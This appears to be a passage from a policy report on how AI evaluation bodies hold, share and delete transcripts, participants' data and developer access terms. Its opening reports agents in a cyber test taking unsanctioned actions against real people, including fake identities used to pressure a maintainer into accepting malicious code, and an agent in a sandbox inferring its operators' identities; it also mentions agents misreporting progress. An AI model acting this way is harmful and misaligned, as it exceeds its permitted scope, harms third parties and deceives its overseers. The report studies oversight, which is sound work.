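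Agents with internet access may collect far more data. AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with live internet access in the test that led to its incident report. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent researched the people who maintain an open-source program, then created fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting malicious code. The transcripts very likely contain the maintainers' names and whatever else the agent found about them.

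AISI worked with GitHub, the site where this happened, to notify the users whom the agent had contacted. Its public summary doesn't say what AISI did with personal details in the transcripts, but it mentions an audit of past evaluations for similar behaviour, which suggests that AISI still had at least some of the older transcripts. Deleting them all promptly would have protected anyone named in them, but it would also have made much of the audit impossible.

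Transcripts can also contain information about staff. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Participants in experiments also talk about other people. A participant who asks a chatbot for marriage advice, for example, is describing a spouse who never agreed to take part. The participant's consent doesn't cover the spouse, and searching for the participant's details won't find the spouse's.

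### Incident reports, access logs and other agencies' material

An evaluation body may receive incident reports from developers, users or victims, and it also writes its own. These reports can name the person harmed, the person who complained and the suspected attacker. A leak could harm the victim again or give other attackers a method to copy. The body should count reports that identify people separately from purely technical ones, such as a description of a software flaw.

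Access logs come from the body's own computer systems and record which staff and contractors opened which files, and when. They are personal data about those workers. A public inventory should leave out the names, because they would tell a hostile intelligence service who can open the most dangerous files. But the body needs the logs to show that nobody else opened the files. An organisation can have trouble establishing what people can do in its systems, as the US Treasury did with DOGE staff and its payment systems. The inventory should list contractors separately, because their employers may hold copies of their work.

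Other government agencies may supply test questions, threat information or classified results. The supplying agency usually keeps control over who sees its material, and the evaluation body may need permission even to describe it. Some of the material could be personal, such as a file on a suspected hacker. A leak could reveal what the government knows and how it found out. The evaluation body may be able to say publicly only that it holds such material and whether any of it concerns identifiable people.

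### A one-page inventory

In a hypothetical evaluation of one model, testers write 2,000 questions and run each five times, which gives 10,000 transcripts. They also recruit 200 participants, who each have one conversation with the model about their health. Twelve staff and three contractors can access the material, so the access logs cover 15 people.

To estimate how many of the 10,000 transcripts contain personal data, reviewers read 500 chosen at random. They find a real person's details in two, or 0.4%, which suggests about 40 in the full set. With so few cases, the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 144 transcripts. Even if they had found none, as many as 60 or so transcripts could plausibly have contained personal details.

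The body could then publish this table, in which every entry is invented:

| Data held | Amount | Source and owner | Personal data? | Main harm if it leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | One login to a version with reduced safeguards; no weights | Developer | No | Misuse of a model that refuses less |
| Test questions | 2,000 | Written and owned by the body | No | Spoiled tests; help for attackers |
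| Transcripts of model outputs | 10,000 | Test software; the body and the developer both have rights | In about 40 (range 5 to 144) | Exposure of attack methods and private details |
| Participants' records | 200 people: conversations and survey answers | Participants, through a recruitment company | Yes, including health | Embarrassment or discrimination |
| Users' conversations or usage statistics from the developer | None | – | – | – |
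| Incident reports | None | – | – | – |
| Access logs | 12 staff and 3 contractors | The body's computer systems | Yes | Hostile targeting of workers |
| Other agencies' material | Some; amount not published | Supplying agency | No | Exposure of what the government knows |

The rows marked "None" take the least effort to write, and one of them shows that the body has no data from users' conversations. If the body left that row out, readers could not tell whether it had no such data or had chosen not to mention it.

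The participants' 200 conversations are listed separately from the 10,000 test transcripts because they are personal data from the moment they are collected. A single total of 10,200 would hide this difference. The body should also avoid publishing a breakdown of the 200 people by age, town and illness, since some combinations would describe only one person.

Below the table, the body should list the outside companies that hold copies, such as the developer and the recruitment company, and link to its data protocol. It should also name the data controller, the organisation legally responsible for the personal data, so that participants know whom to ask for a copy of their records. At UK AISI, the controller is not obvious because the institute's privacy notices name the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while its GOV.UK page describes it as part of the Cabinet Office. The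 notices may be out of date.

The body should date the page and keep earlier versions online. If a developer later hands over users' conversations, the body will have to change "None" to a number, and anyone comparing the two versions will see when that happened.

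## Publishing the rules for keeping, sharing and deleting data

An inventory shows what data an evaluation body holds. Readers also need the body's data protocol, which sets out in writing who may see each kind of data, where the data may go and when the body deletes it.

A published rule is useful to outsiders only if some evidence could show that the body had broken it. In its notice for job applicants, AISI promises to keep personal information only "for as long as necessary", a promise that would be hard to prove broken on any date. But AISI also states that it keeps an unsuccessful applicant's name, email address and phone number for one year after their most recent application. An applicant who asks for a copy of their records 13 months after last applying can find out whether AISI has deleted those details.

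### What a data protocol should contain

The wording in this table is invented, as if a UK body had run the hypothetical evaluation from the inventory, which included participants' conversations about their health.

| Item | Vague statement | Statement that someone can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | "To support AI safety" | "To measure how often this model gives unsafe health advice" |
| Legal basis | "In line with applicable law" | "Public task, UK GDPR Article 6(1)(e); for health data, research, Article 9(2)(j)" |
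| Access | "Authorised personnel only" | "12 staff and three contractors, whose access ends 30 days after we publish the results" |
| Storage and security | "Appropriate security measures" | "We encrypt all records and keep them in the UK. An outside firm last audited the system in May 2026" |
| Retention | "As long as necessary" | "Participants' conversations: 12 months after the last one. Other transcripts: three years after the results" |
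| Deletion | "We delete data securely" | "We overwrite backups within 90 days and publish the date on which we finish" |
| Sharing | "With trusted partners" | "Test transcripts go to CAISI. Participants' conversations go to nobody, unless a court orders it" |
| Reuse | "For research purposes" | "We train no models on participants' conversations. We list every new study that uses them" |
| Breach | "We will inform people where appropriate" | "We tell participants and the developer within 72 hours, and publish a summary within 30 days" |

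The public can check some of these statements directly, such as whether a breach summary appeared on time. Checking others, such as the number of people with access, requires inspecting the body's logs. The exact wording still matters, because "authorised personnel only" gives an inspector no figure to compare with the logs.

The stated purpose for collecting data limits most of the other rules. If a body collects conversations "to support AI safety", almost any later study fits that description, so participants can't tell what they have agreed to.

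UK and EU law also require an organisation to have a legal basis, one of a set of permitted grounds, for using personal data. Participants in AISI's persuasion studies gave informed consent to take part, but that consent is not necessarily the legal basis for using their data. If the legal basis is consent, participants can withdraw it, and the body must then stop using their data. Government researchers often rely instead on "public task", which covers work in the public interest and gives participants only a weaker right to object. Using health data or data on political opinions requires a second ground. In its recruitment notice, AISI cites the article of law it relies on for each stage of hiring, and a separate one for health data, so it could presumably do the same for an experiment.

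Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only as much access as a task needs, and only for a limited time. They list "access persistence", such as a login that still works after the test has ended, as one of seven security risks. If the protocol includes an end date, an inspector can check whether access ended on time. UK AISI probably has the records to support such a check. Its June 2026 announcement, *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, described a layer of software between its researchers and the developers' models that lets an organisation audit each call to a model. The announcement doesn't specify who may read the resulting logs or how long AISI keeps them.

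Bodies have more reason to be vague about security, since a detailed description could help a thief. But they can usually say more than Singapore AISI's *Privacy Statement*, which mentions only "appropriate security technologies". For job applicants' data, AISI names the recruitment company Greenhouse and the hosting companies Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and states that the data stays within the UK and the European Economic Area. A body might reasonably decline to name the company that hosts its most dangerous transcripts, but it could still publish the country where they are stored, whether it encrypts them, and the date of the last audit.

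A retention rule needs to state when the period starts as well as how long it lasts. AISI keeps recruitment documents for six years, but its notice does not specify when the six years begin. The right length also depends on the kind of data. *Accounting*, a security standard from the UK's Ministry of Justice, sets a default limit of two years for security logs and warns that logs can accidentally contain personal data. Evaluation transcripts may need to be kept longer, because AISI had to go back through past evaluations after an agent acted against real people in July 2026. As a compromise, an evaluation body could search transcripts for personal details soon after a test, remove any it finds, and keep the rest for several years. Reviewers would miss some details, so the body would still need a final deletion date.

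### Deleting, sharing and reusing data

An evaluation body can never fully prove that it has deleted data. It can publish the date of deletion and the number of files, and an inspector can confirm that the files are gone from the main system, but neither can show that no copy survives elsewhere. Surviving copies are usually in backups. If a body deletes transcripts on 1 March and takes 90 days to overwrite its backups, the last copy may survive until 30 May.

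A stronger method is to encrypt each evaluation's files with a separate key and later destroy that key. This makes the files unreadable everywhere, including in backups, unless someone has copied the key or saved an unencrypted version.

Deleting conversations also does not remove their influence from a model trained on them. AISI's 2025 persuasion study trained a version of GPT-4o this way, so a protocol for it would have to cover the trained model as well as the files.

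The law limits what public bodies may delete. US agencies may destroy federal records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved, and British departments have duties under the Public Records Act 1958. A promise to erase everything at the end of a test might therefore be unlawful. By contrast, the EU AI Act requires the authorities that enforce it to delete data as soon as they no longer need it. But unless the protocol gives a date, outsiders cannot tell when that need ended.

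Vague wording leaves the most room for interpretation in rules on sharing data with foreign partners. CAISI and UK AISI have tested models together, and both countries belong to an international network of evaluation bodies. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In May 2026, UK AISI also announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to "share research findings". This phrase most naturally means papers and results, but it could also cover transcripts. A protocol should state who receives data, what kind each recipient gets and whether the recipient may pass it on. Once a transcript reaches another country, that country's secrecy and disclosure laws apply to the copy.

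A blanket ban on reusing data would be a mistake. UK AISI increasingly analyses transcripts from its evaluations because two agents with similar pass rates may behave differently, with one more prone to disruptive actions or to misreporting its progress. A bug in the test can also make a model look weaker than it is. CAISI does similar work, and NIST describes a guide to building tools that search transcripts, based on several evaluators' projects. Few people would object to this use of test transcripts. They are more likely to object to the reuse of participants' conversations, particularly to train a persuasive model, so the invented protocol treats the two separately.

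Privacy law doesn't cover every breach at an evaluation body. In the UK and the EU, a public body generally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the data protection regulator, and it must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. US agencies must tell Congress about a major security incident within seven days. But if someone steals a login to a model without safeguards, the theft may involve no personal data, in which case the privacy rules wouldn't apply. The theft would put the developer and anyone the thief attacks at risk, and the body would have to promise in its own protocol to warn them.

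### Which documents the law requires

Several laws already require public bodies to write down much of this, but they were designed for databases about people and often don't cover AI evaluations.

| Document | What triggers it | Must the body publish it? | Where evaluation data escapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US privacy impact assessment | A new system or collection with identifiable information about the public | Yes, if practicable | National security systems; systems that officials judge to hold no such information |
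| US system of records notice | Staff look up records by a person's name or identifier | Yes | Transcripts filed by test number; data about most foreigners |
| UK privacy notice | Collecting or using personal data | No, but it must normally reach the person | A consent form satisfies the duty without informing the public |
| UK data protection impact assessment | Processing likely to put people's rights at high risk | No | The body can keep the whole document internal |
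| UK algorithmic transparency record | A tool that strongly influences public decisions or deals directly with the public | Yes | Testing a model is not the same as using it to make decisions |
| EU record of processing | Any use of personal data by an EU institution | Yes | Model access, test questions and other non-personal data |

In the United States, the first duty comes from section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002. According to a U.S. Department of Commerce brochure, an agency must assess privacy before it develops or buys a system that handles identifiable information about the public. The Act also covers new electronic collections from ten or more people. It exempts national security systems, and an agency may withhold an assessment to protect classified or sensitive information in it.

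CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so the department's forms show what an assessment of CAISI's systems would contain. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2022), a blank template, includes questions about where a system is located and whether it connects to other systems. A data protocol needs checkable facts like these. The department's *Privacy Program Plan* also includes a form for a privacy threshold analysis, a shorter review that officials use to decide whether they need a full assessment. If officials concluded that CAISI's transcripts did not need one, publishing the threshold analysis would let outsiders see why.

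No privacy impact assessment specific to CAISI appears to be public, though an assessment of a wider NIST system could cover its computers. NIST does produce these assessments for research. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment for the 730-01 EL Managed Infrastructure System* (2024) covers a laboratory's computer system and accompanied a request to collect data on how communities cope with disasters. If CAISI surveys members of the public for a study, an assessment may therefore be among the papers that NIST files to get the survey approved.

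The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for each system of records. The notice must describe whose records the system holds, the routine reasons for sharing them, and how the agency stores and disposes of them. This notice would answer most of the questions in the protocol, but the requirement covers only records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or other identifier. In *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996), a federal appeals court held that files from a NIST grant programme were not a system of records because NIST's staff did not in practice search them by name, although they could have.

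A typical evaluation transcript does not require a notice either, even if a maintainer's name appears in the text, because testers look it up by model and test number. A file of participants indexed by code number probably would require one. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so if CAISI's agent researched a programmer in Berlin, the Act would not normally cover the result.

### What UK AISI has published, and the EU register

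UK law is broader because it covers any personal data, including a name that appears in a transcript by accident. A body that collects data directly from someone must tell them at the time why it wants the data, what its legal basis is, who will receive the data and how long it will keep it. If the data came from somewhere else, the body normally has a month to tell them. It may skip this if finding and contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect them in other ways, including by publishing what it would have told them. A general notice about personal data in test transcripts would be an obvious way to do that.

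UK AISI's notice for website visitors also appears, word for word, on the AISI site for the Alignment Project, which funds outside research. The notice is fairly precise about small matters, such as deleting web analytics after two months and keeping enquiries for up to 12 months unless AISI needs them longer for legal or audit purposes. AISI appears not to have published a notice for participants in its experiments or for people whose details end up in transcripts. This may still be lawful, because consent forms can satisfy the duty to participants and an exemption may cover some of the transcripts.

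British officials publish privacy notices for single research projects. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *Edge AI Security Research privacy notice* (2025) for interviews in which the researchers needed only names, job titles and contact details. Ipsos UK (2026), a polling company, published one for DSIT's study of the AI sector. The case for a public notice is much stronger for AISI's month-long study of human–AI relationships because it collected depression scores.

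The confusion over AISI's data controller comes from a government reorganisation. In July 2026 the UK government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, as it announced in *Machinery of Government changes*. At the end of August, AISI's notice for website visitors still named the old department as controller and gave its address for complaints. The department's notice for another project, the *Public Engagement Survey* (2025), has a correction dated 1 October that reflects the move. AISI may have since corrected its own notice. The delay is minor, but a participant who wanted a copy of their conversations that summer would have had an out-of-date address.

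A large study of mental health or political opinions could easily require a data protection impact assessment, but officials don't have to publish it. Departments must publish algorithmic transparency records on GOV.UK, under a government policy rather than an act of Parliament. These records describe tools that the government uses, such as a program that ranks benefit claims for checking. A dangerous-capability test would not normally need a record. A persuasion study is harder to classify because the chatbot talks to members of the public, but the study's purpose is research and the chatbot makes no decisions about them.

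The EU has the broadest publication duty. Under Regulation 2018/1725, the data protection law for EU institutions, the European Commission must keep a public register of how it processes personal data. The duty applies whether or not the processing is high-risk, and however staff look up the files. Each entry gives the purpose, the kinds of people and data, the recipients, any transfers outside the EU and, where possible, the deletion deadline. If the EU AI Office's evaluations involve personal data, the register should have an entry covering them. Anyone can search the register, and critics should do so before saying the office has disclosed nothing. However, one entry can cover many activities, and it need not mention model weights or test questions.

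### Testing without seeing everything

Some technical methods reduce how much data anyone has to be trusted with. In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source software for working on confidential data. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will study ways to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the test has to stay confidential. They will use PySyft, OpenMined's main program, and the results will feed into voluntary standards. The announcement doesn't commit CAISI to using these methods in its tests of unreleased models, and it has no rules on retention or deletion.

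The simplest use of PySyft hides only the data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial with the French video platform Dailymotion. The company put records of its video recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers invented data in the same format. The researchers used the invented data to write a program that tested whether Dailymotion's algorithm disproportionately favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion read the program, approved it and ran it on the real records. The researchers learned that the algorithm did not disproportionately favour these videos, without seeing the records themselves. EleutherAI, an AI research group, used the same software to let outsiders examine a language model's unpublished training data.

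An evaluation body could use this to study real users' conversations without holding any. A developer would keep the conversations, and the body would send a program that counts, for instance, how often the model gave dangerous medical advice. The body could then truthfully list "None" for users' conversations in its inventory.

Hiding both the model and the test is harder and requires a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to look into. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it. The chip also signs a "fingerprint" of the running software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The developer and the evaluator each compare the fingerprint with the one they expect. If it matches, the developer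 sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions. Both approve the code, and the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

UK AISI and Anthropic tried this with OpenMined in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but computing and moving files took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. No secrets were at stake because the partners used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

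The first test with real confidential material took place in August 2026, using Google DeepMind's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's institute used its own questions about harmful content. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google had previously relied on contracts and promises not to log the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the model's answers either.

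| Set-up | What the evaluator sees | What the owner of the model or data sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary test on the developer's servers | The model's answers | Questions and answers |
| Hidden data (Dailymotion) | Invented sample data and the approved result | The researchers' program and its purpose |
| Hidden model and test, 2024 trial | The result and the model's design, but not its weights | The code that runs the test, but not the questions |
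| Hidden model and test, 2026 trial | The model's answers, but not its weights | Neither the questions nor the answers |

### What the method cannot guarantee

Enclaves move trust from the two parties to the companies that make and run the hardware. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the protection holds if the chip manufacturer and the cloud company do not work together against the user. In the 2026 trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the service that signed and verified the fingerprint. AVERI therefore had to trust the company whose model it was testing, though for less than in an ordinary test.

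The trial fell short of the design in two other ways. Ideally, each side can read the other's code, or at least confirm that any hidden parts call only functions that cannot send data out. Gemini depends on proprietary components that the team could not replace in time, so nobody outside Google could check all of the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code to confirm the fingerprint. Trask and colleagues disclose these limits in their paper, and an evaluation body that used the method should publish a similar list.

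Enclaves can leak information indirectly, for example through the time a computation takes. The problem grows when a model is too large for one chip and many chips have to exchange data. The 2026 trial used a single chip. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (January 2026) still listed better resistance to such leaks among the advances that AI systems need.

Even a perfect enclave would not show that the developer had supplied the right model. A company could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a different one. Beers and Toner mention that future versions could protect against such swaps. In the set-ups they describe, the developer can also refuse any question, so the method can't replace a legal power to demand answers.

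Results can reveal personal data too, even if nobody sees the underlying records. Suppose a researcher asks for the total depression score of 200 participants and gets 1,600. A second approved question covers everyone except one man and returns 1,584, so his score must be 16. Software can prevent this by adding a little random noise to each answer. A reviewer can also refuse the second question, but only if they notice that the two answers together would reveal his score.

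The method would probably suit written questions better than tests of agents with internet access, since an enclave works by blocking most routes out. A government body would also hold the model's answers, because it would decrypt and grade them as AVERI's staff did. The enclave erases its own copy when it shuts down, but the evaluator's copy remains, and only the data protocol determines who can read it and for how long.

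## Publishing the terms agreed with AI developers

An evaluation body makes promises to the public in its data protocol and to developers in the access agreements under which they let it test their models. These promises can conflict. Suppose the protocol allows the body to keep transcripts for three years, but its agreement with a developer requires it to delete them after 90 days. An inspector who asks for the transcripts in the second year will find nothing, and nobody who read only the protocol could have predicted this. Outsiders therefore also need to see the main terms of the access agreements.

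### What an access agreement settles

The parties have to agree on which models the body will test. If the terms cover "major new models," someone must decide whether a cheaper version of last year's model counts as major. The timing of access also matters, because testers who receive a model three days before its release may find a serious problem when the developer has little time left to fix it.

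The agreement should also specify which version of the model the testers get. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains why this affects what a result means. Tests of the model without safeguards estimate what an attacker could do after bypassing them or stealing the weights. Tests of the version that customers use show how well the safeguards work. A model with dangerous abilities that reliably refuses dangerous requests may be safe to sell as a monitored online service, but not to publish as a downloadable file. Someone who learns only that it refused nearly every dangerous request can't tell whether it has those abilities.

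Labels don't always show how far a model's safeguards were reduced. Meta described some of its cyber tests as "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues point out that the models still refused some requests. An agreement could avoid this problem by setting a maximum refusal rate for the version with reduced safeguards.

Another term covers whether other agencies and foreign partners may see the results, or only the body's staff. Unless the agreement settles who owns the transcripts, it may be unclear who can publish them or train a model on them.

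The developer may have a right to read a draft report, to correct errors and remove trade secrets, or to block publication. A veto would distort the public's view of all the tested models. Suppose a body tests ten models and four do badly. If developers block three of the four bad reports, readers see seven reports, one of which is bad. The share of bad results then appears to be 14% instead of 40%.

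The last terms cover how much notice each side must give to end the agreement, when the testers' logins stop working, and what happens to unfinished reports. A developer that can withdraw immediately and take its results with it has a veto in practice, even if the agreement doesn't grant one.

### What is public about the American agreements

CAISI's agreements with the five companies do not appear to be public, although the announcements are. The table compares the August 2024 announcement with NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from May 2026.

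| Term | August 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI | May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | A memorandum of understanding with each company | "Agreements" |
| Models and timing | "Major new models", before and after release | Models before release, with further assessment afterwards |
| Safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or no safeguards |
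| Who takes part | The US institute, working with its UK counterpart on feedback | Evaluators from across the US government |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |
| Retention and deletion | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Ownership, veto, ending | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The page about the 2024 agreements is dated 29 August of that year, but NIST updated it in February 2025, so an earlier version may have contained more. The two opening paragraphs, which describe the memoranda, match those NIST emailed to subscribers when it announced the agreements, and they don't mention retention or deletion in either place.

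Both announcements are vague about sharing. The 2024 plan for joint feedback with the UK institute implies that the institute would see at least some findings. The 2026 announcement mentions "information-sharing" but doesn't specify who shares what with whom. It also names the TRAINS Taskforce, a CAISI-convened group of experts from several agencies, through which evaluators give feedback. CAISI therefore probably shares findings with other bodies, but an outsider can't tell whether it shares full transcripts.

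By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, so a lot of material depends on these unpublished terms. The older terms have also changed. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI now "reflect updated MOUs". NIST said, without specifying which terms changed, that the renegotiation brought the partnerships into line with the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI action plan.

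Even the 2026 announcement proved hard to find. Rozen (2026) of Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that on 11 May, six days after the announcement appeared, its link on the Commerce Department's website led to an error message, and later to CAISI's website. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions, and the reason remains unclear.

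NIST had posted the announcement on its own site on 5 May, and copies of that version survive. No public source appears to establish whether the department restored its page or whether NIST's version stayed online throughout. The page may have been removed in a routine website clean-up. The announcement contained hardly any detailed terms, so its removal hid little about them. But a body that removes a page about its agreements should leave a dated note at the same address explaining why. Otherwise readers may wonder whether the agreements are still in force.

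### Memoranda that governments have published

The UK government has published at least two memoranda with developers in full. The more detailed one is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). It lasts 36 months, is not legally binding and provides for Google DeepMind to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models. "Priority" could mean before the public, before other governments or ahead of ordinary customers. The memorandum has no terms on reduced safeguards, ownership of results or a veto.

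The memorandum does contain one useful rule about data. Neither side may process personal data with the other unless they have "an appropriate data sharing agreement". If Google ever shared its users' conversations with UK AISI under the memorandum, such an agreement should exist, and someone making a freedom of information request could ask for it by name.

Publication also shows readers what else the parties discussed. In the same document, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud agree to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for British departments. The government may therefore become a bigger customer of a company whose models it tests. DSIT states that taking part will neither help nor harm Google in future competitions for contracts. Readers can judge that assurance only because the text was published.

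Small omissions make the memorandum harder to check. Its 36-month term runs from the last signature, but the published text doesn't give the signature dates, so the best estimate of its expiry is around December 2028. The government's side presumably moved with UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, and a note on the page could confirm this.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has even less about testing. One sentence commits UK AISI and the company to continue their research on the abilities and security risks of AI systems. It includes no access terms or end date. The government also planned to use Anthropic's Economic Index, which has data on how people use the company's models. This probably means usage statistics rather than conversations, but the memorandum doesn't specify.

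Both texts allow for separate binding agreements, so the detailed testing terms may be in documents that the public hasn't seen. At least one further document exists, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that UK AISI announced on the day the company's other memorandum came out. UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes "shared access to data and ideas" but doesn't include the research memorandum. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it would share proprietary models, data and ideas. "Data" could mean anything from test scores to users' conversations, and a one-sentence definition would have made the meaning clear.

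A published memorandum also doesn't show whether a test took place. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

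The Australian Government (2026) published its memorandum with Anthropic on the day of signing. The memorandum provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute, has no legal effect, and lets the parties make "separate arrangements" for specific work. Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) is a shorter notice that gives the title, date and a brief summary of the institute's memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, which covers the exchange of information and good practice on evaluation methods. A body that cannot release an older agreement could at least publish a notice like this one.

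### The EU's terms are in the law

The EU AI Office doesn't need an agreement to test a model, and anyone can read the conditions for its tests in the AI Act.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documents that the Act requires a developer to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. In each demand, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, list the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. Officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making a demand.

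Under Article 92, the AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member state representatives, before it evaluates a model. The Commission can then require access to the model through the developer's online interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The Act also requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules for these evaluations. These rules would be the closest EU equivalent to an access agreement.

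Articles 91 and 92 have applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 78, on confidentiality, has applied since August 2025. Article 78 requires officials and outside experts to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests, and to request only data they strictly need. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep it confidential. A developer therefore has no general right to veto an evaluation, but it can object to a report that would reveal its trade secrets.

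The Commission's powers are mostly useful after a model is released, because the Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. For pre-deployment evaluation, EU bodies depend largely on developers' cooperation. In September 2026, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, its Mythos 5 model rather than the newer Mythos 5.1, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

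### The EO 14409 framework

The American framework for early access under Executive Order 14409 remains unpublished, but the order, published in the Federal Register, sets out the framework's main parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help choose the trusted partners that get the model next.

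The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks the model), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It leaves the content of these requirements to the framework. It does not specify how long agencies may keep transcripts or when they must delete them.

In the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to other trusted partners. Press reports often describe them as the period before public release, as *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) does. If a developer planned to release a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 29 October, the government could have access from 1 September, 58 days before the public. The order doesn't make clear whether the government's access must stop when the partners'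 access begins.

The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer whose model leaked could not sue under the order's confidentiality conditions and would have to rely on another law or its own contract. The contract therefore matters even to companies that trust the order.

The order makes the measurement of models' cyber abilities classified, but not the access terms. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) says the threshold for a covered model is also classified, and reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework.

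Some of the terms have reached the press through people briefed on White House meetings. On 4 August Axios reported that the framework:

- covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither phrase;
- requires storage of the models in high-security environments;
- requires detailed logs of who accesses them;
- limits employees' access during the 30 days;
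- gives the review to officials from several parts of the administration rather than one office.

The report doesn't specify whose employees face the limit. A limit on government employees protects the developer's secrets, while a limit on the developer's employees might stop the company from changing a model during the review. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix problems.

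The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. Mitchell reported for the Daily Signal that officials told companies this could change. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* adds that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

These reports come from unnamed sources, and the final text may differ. If the reports are right, the framework is stricter about access than anything in CAISI's announcements, and overseers could also inspect the logs. These safeguards matter because collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers, as the Congressional Research Service warned.

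### Sorting the clauses

In Mitchell's article, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The terms agreed with developers can sensibly be divided along the same line, as the table does for typical clauses.

| Clause | How much to publish | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
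| Parties, dates, legal force | In full | Companies already announce these partnerships |
| Kinds of model, and how early the body gets them | In full | A general rule reveals no product plans |
| Names of unreleased models | Nothing before release, then in full | Rivals could learn what is coming |
| Version tested | In summary: whether it has safeguards, and how the parties define "reduced" | Readers need this to interpret results; the method of removal would help attackers |
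| Agencies and countries that may see results | In full, or as a number where a name is classified | Secrecy and disclosure rules differ between them |
| Retention, deletion, reuse | In full | These rules reveal nothing about the model |
| Security measures | In summary | The details would help a thief |
| Ownership and the developer's rights over reports | In full | Readers need to know whether the developer could have blocked a report |
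| Ending the agreement | In full | A developer might use withdrawal as a veto |
| Logins, model design, test questions, exact thresholds | Not at all | Disclosure would expose the model or spoil the test |

A developer that knows the exact score at which a model becomes "covered" could train its model to fall just short. This is an argument for keeping thresholds secret, but the order allows officials to share the assessments with developers. Secrecy may still work against foreign adversaries, but it does less to stop gaming by developers, who have the most to gain from it. Officials could address this by changing the test questions regularly.

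A body can split the agreement into a main text and a confidential annex. The main text would contain the clauses for publication and use the same standard terms for every developer. The annex would contain the logins, technical details and names of unreleased models. Officials could then publish the main text without reviewing it line by line, and readers could compare companies by looking for departures from the standard terms.

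### Would developers stop cooperating?

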